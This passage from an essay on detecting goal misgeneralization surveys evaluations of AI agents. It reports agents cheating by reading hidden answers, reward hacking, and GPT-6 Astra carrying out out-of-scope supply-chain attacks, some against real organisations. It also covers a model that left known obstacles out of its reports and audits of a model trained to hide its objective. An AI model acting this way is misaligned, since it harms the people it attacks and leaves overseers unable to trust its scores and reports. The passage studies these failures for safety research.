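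The time horizon is about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours) if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's standard rule, and over 270 hours if it counts as success. Leaving out the runs with cheating gives 71 hours, but the interval widens to between 13 and 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks have no data left. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

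All three calculations use the same model actions and differ only in how those actions are labeled. A person had to decide that reading the hidden answer was not an acceptable way to solve the task. Without that decision, the transcripts are compatible with time horizons more than 20 times apart. Even with it, the time horizon is an imperfect measure of skill, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly.

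AISI has a similar problem with its cybersecurity evaluations, in which a model has to find a hidden sequence of characters called a flag. A program can check the flag automatically, but the flag does not show how the model obtained it. AISI therefore sets a scope and rules for each task, and its staff read the transcripts to check that cheating has not inflated the scores. It found cheating in all of these evaluations. To the best of its knowledge, no cheating went undetected in the results it published, but its reviewers could have missed some.

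A December 2026 result shows how much such a check can reveal about skill. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI asked models to take control of part of a simulated company network, which they could prove by recovering an administrator's password data. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The newer Astra model took a median of 15.4 hours and the older one 42.6 hours. A misconfigured router made the network easier to enter than AISI intended, but recovering the password data counts as a success however a model got in.

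In September 2026, AISI published the separate test in which GPT-6 Astra went beyond what the task allowed. It measured how often models completed a supply-chain attack, which means slipping harmful code into software that other people rely on. According to Help Net Security, the older GPT-5.5 never completed one, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. AISI ran the test in a simulation, with the classifiers that normally block such activity switched off. The task asked for attacks within a scope that AISI had set, and the supply-chain attacks were violations only because they fell outside it.

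These rates count only completed attacks, so they still mix skill with objective. The zero for GPT-5.5 could partly reflect a lack of the skill to complete an attack. AISI also found that GPT-6 Astra engaged in unsanctioned activities more often in general, so skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference. A better comparison would report attempts and completions separately.

OpenAI's own tests ranked the same models in the opposite order. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI describes it as the better aligned of the two. Both results can be correct, because the two organizations defined misbehavior differently and tested different situations. OpenAI's tasks resembled ordinary work at the company, while AISI set up opportunities for an attack that earlier incidents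 had suggested. A model can improve on one target distribution and get worse on another, so a single score for its objective would be as hard to interpret as a single accuracy for all possible distribution shifts.

In late September, OpenAI also held back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its behavior rather than a score for skill. The model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI abandoned that version and released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. In passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026) describes the new model as similar on most alignment evaluations to GPT-6 Astra, the last model OpenAI had released, but more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work.

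UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports on a test of reward hacking, which here means getting a high score without doing the assigned task. Across 25 scenarios, the testing company Gray Swan found a rate of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Such a large difference between advanced models suggests that reward hacking does not simply follow from skill. But Gray Swan had to write scenarios in which it could recognize a false success, so a low rate on these 25 is little evidence about kinds of reward hacking that nobody has anticipated.

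AISI built its September test partly on information from earlier incidents and calls the detection of entirely new failures an urgent open question.

### Audits of models with a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could find a wrong goal in a language model without being told what it was. The researchers gave the model this goal themselves so that they could check the auditors' answers. They trained it on invented documents about 52 supposed flaws in reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to one document, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then rewarded the model for exploiting some of these flaws.

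The model also began to exploit flaws that were not part of this second stage. It had apparently learned a general goal of doing whatever reward models score highly, not just a list of habits. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this when asked.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal. They searched the training data, tried prompts designed to expose the goal, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the answers, did not find it.

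Even the fourth team had more to work with than a label-free estimator, because it could choose its own inputs and its members could notice when an answer seemed odd. Chocolate in a savory recipe, for example, is a clue only to someone who knows what such a recipe usually contains. The successful teams also needed this judgment, because a network's internal activity does not show which goals its designers would object to.

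The audit was in some ways easier than finding a goal that had arisen by accident. The training data contained documents that described the flaws directly, so a search could find them, whereas nothing in CoinRun's training levels describes the goal of running to the wall. The teams also knew there was something to find, which an auditor of an ordinary model would not know.

Later work tried to automate such audits. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave the same model to an AI agent with similar tools. It identified the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, or 42% when the researchers combined the findings of many separate investigations. *AuditBench* (2026) extended the approach to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior. Its auditing agent did best with tools that generated varied prompts and needed no access to the weights. The fourth team's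 failure therefore looks less like a general rule. But an agent that chooses its prompts is still experimenting on the model, much as Amin and Singh's experimenter rearranged the walls of a maze.

*AuditBench* also found that some tools worked well by themselves but did not help the agent, and that success depended heavily on the method used to train the hidden behavior into a model. High success rates on models with deliberately trained hidden behaviors may therefore not carry over to goals that emerge in ordinary training.

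### How far the known examples extend

The incidents with deployed agents may not be examples of goal misgeneralization. Some may come from misspecified rewards, for example if training gave a model full marks for submitting answers it found in hidden files. A developer could test this by applying the training reward to an incident's transcript. A high reward would point to misspecification and a low one to misgeneralization. Outside evaluators such as METR usually cannot run this test because they do not have the training reward.

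Unclear instructions are another possible cause. In AISI's July incident, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. AISI had given them internet access to download tools. The prompt listed the networks in scope but, as OpenAI notes, did not explicitly say how the agents could and could not use the open internet. AISI regards this omission as a possible contributing cause. SecurityBrief UK reports that AISI attributes the behavior to an agent persistently pursuing the objective it had been given, which would mean that the agent had the right goal but too few limits on how to pursue it.

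Clearer instructions did not fully solve the problem in AISI's later simulations. According to Help Net Security, AISI reworded the task to limit it explicitly to a list of local systems, but GPT-6 Astra still completed an attack on the simulated internet in some runs. Shah and colleagues' definition also weakens the objection. An agent that usually stays within its scope under clearer instructions counts as having the capability that the intended goal requires, because the definition allows for a better prompt. If the agent leaves that scope under the original instructions, its behavior may fit the definition, provided that the designers intended the same thing in both cases.

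Anthropic's incidents fit goal misgeneralization less well, because the models had false information about where they were. In Ngo and colleagues' terms, an agent that attacks a real company because it believes the company is simulated may have mispredicted the outcome of its actions rather than valued that outcome wrongly. If so, better information should be enough to stop it.

Thorstad objects to the argument from instrumental convergence, which holds that advanced AI systems will seek power over people because power is useful for almost any goal. In his view, the usefulness of power does not show that an agent would do anything to get it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Misalignment can also be harmless, as in a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea. A prediction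 of catastrophe requires misalignment so severe that an agent would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to achieve its goal.

Goal misgeneralization might cause such severe misalignment, but Thorstad argues that no known example is close to that severe. Many of the examples involve very simple agents, like the one in the keys-and-chests game. He expects the range of likely misgeneralizations to narrow as systems become more capable and train on more varied data. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would collect keys and ignore the chests, it answered that it would not and explained why doing so would be a mistake.

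That answer is weaker evidence than it appears, because explaining the intended goal is a capability that a model with the wrong goal can also have. GPT-6 Astra sometimes asked for permission before an attack and sometimes noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated, yet it went ahead. Answering a question in a chat about what it would do is also a different situation for an agent from working for hours on a difficult task. Evaluators would have to compare what a model says with what it does in the same circumstances.

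The recent incidents also involve highly capable models trained on very varied data, so this kind of misbehavior is not limited to simple systems. But these incidents do not refute Thorstad's main claim. The agents in AISI's tests were trying to complete narrow assignments, and nothing in the published results suggests that they sought lasting power over anyone. The claim that an agent that exceeds its scope would also disempower humanity still needs a separate argument.

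Detection is worthwhile even if that step never happens. Thorstad himself grants that some misgeneralization may arise and go undetected. A hospital would want to know if its X-ray classifier was recognizing hospitals instead of pneumonia, and the organizations that Claude broke into had reason to care about the failure whatever its cause. Failures with limited consequences also let researchers compare a detector's output with the correct answer before they have to rely on it where a mistake would do more harm.
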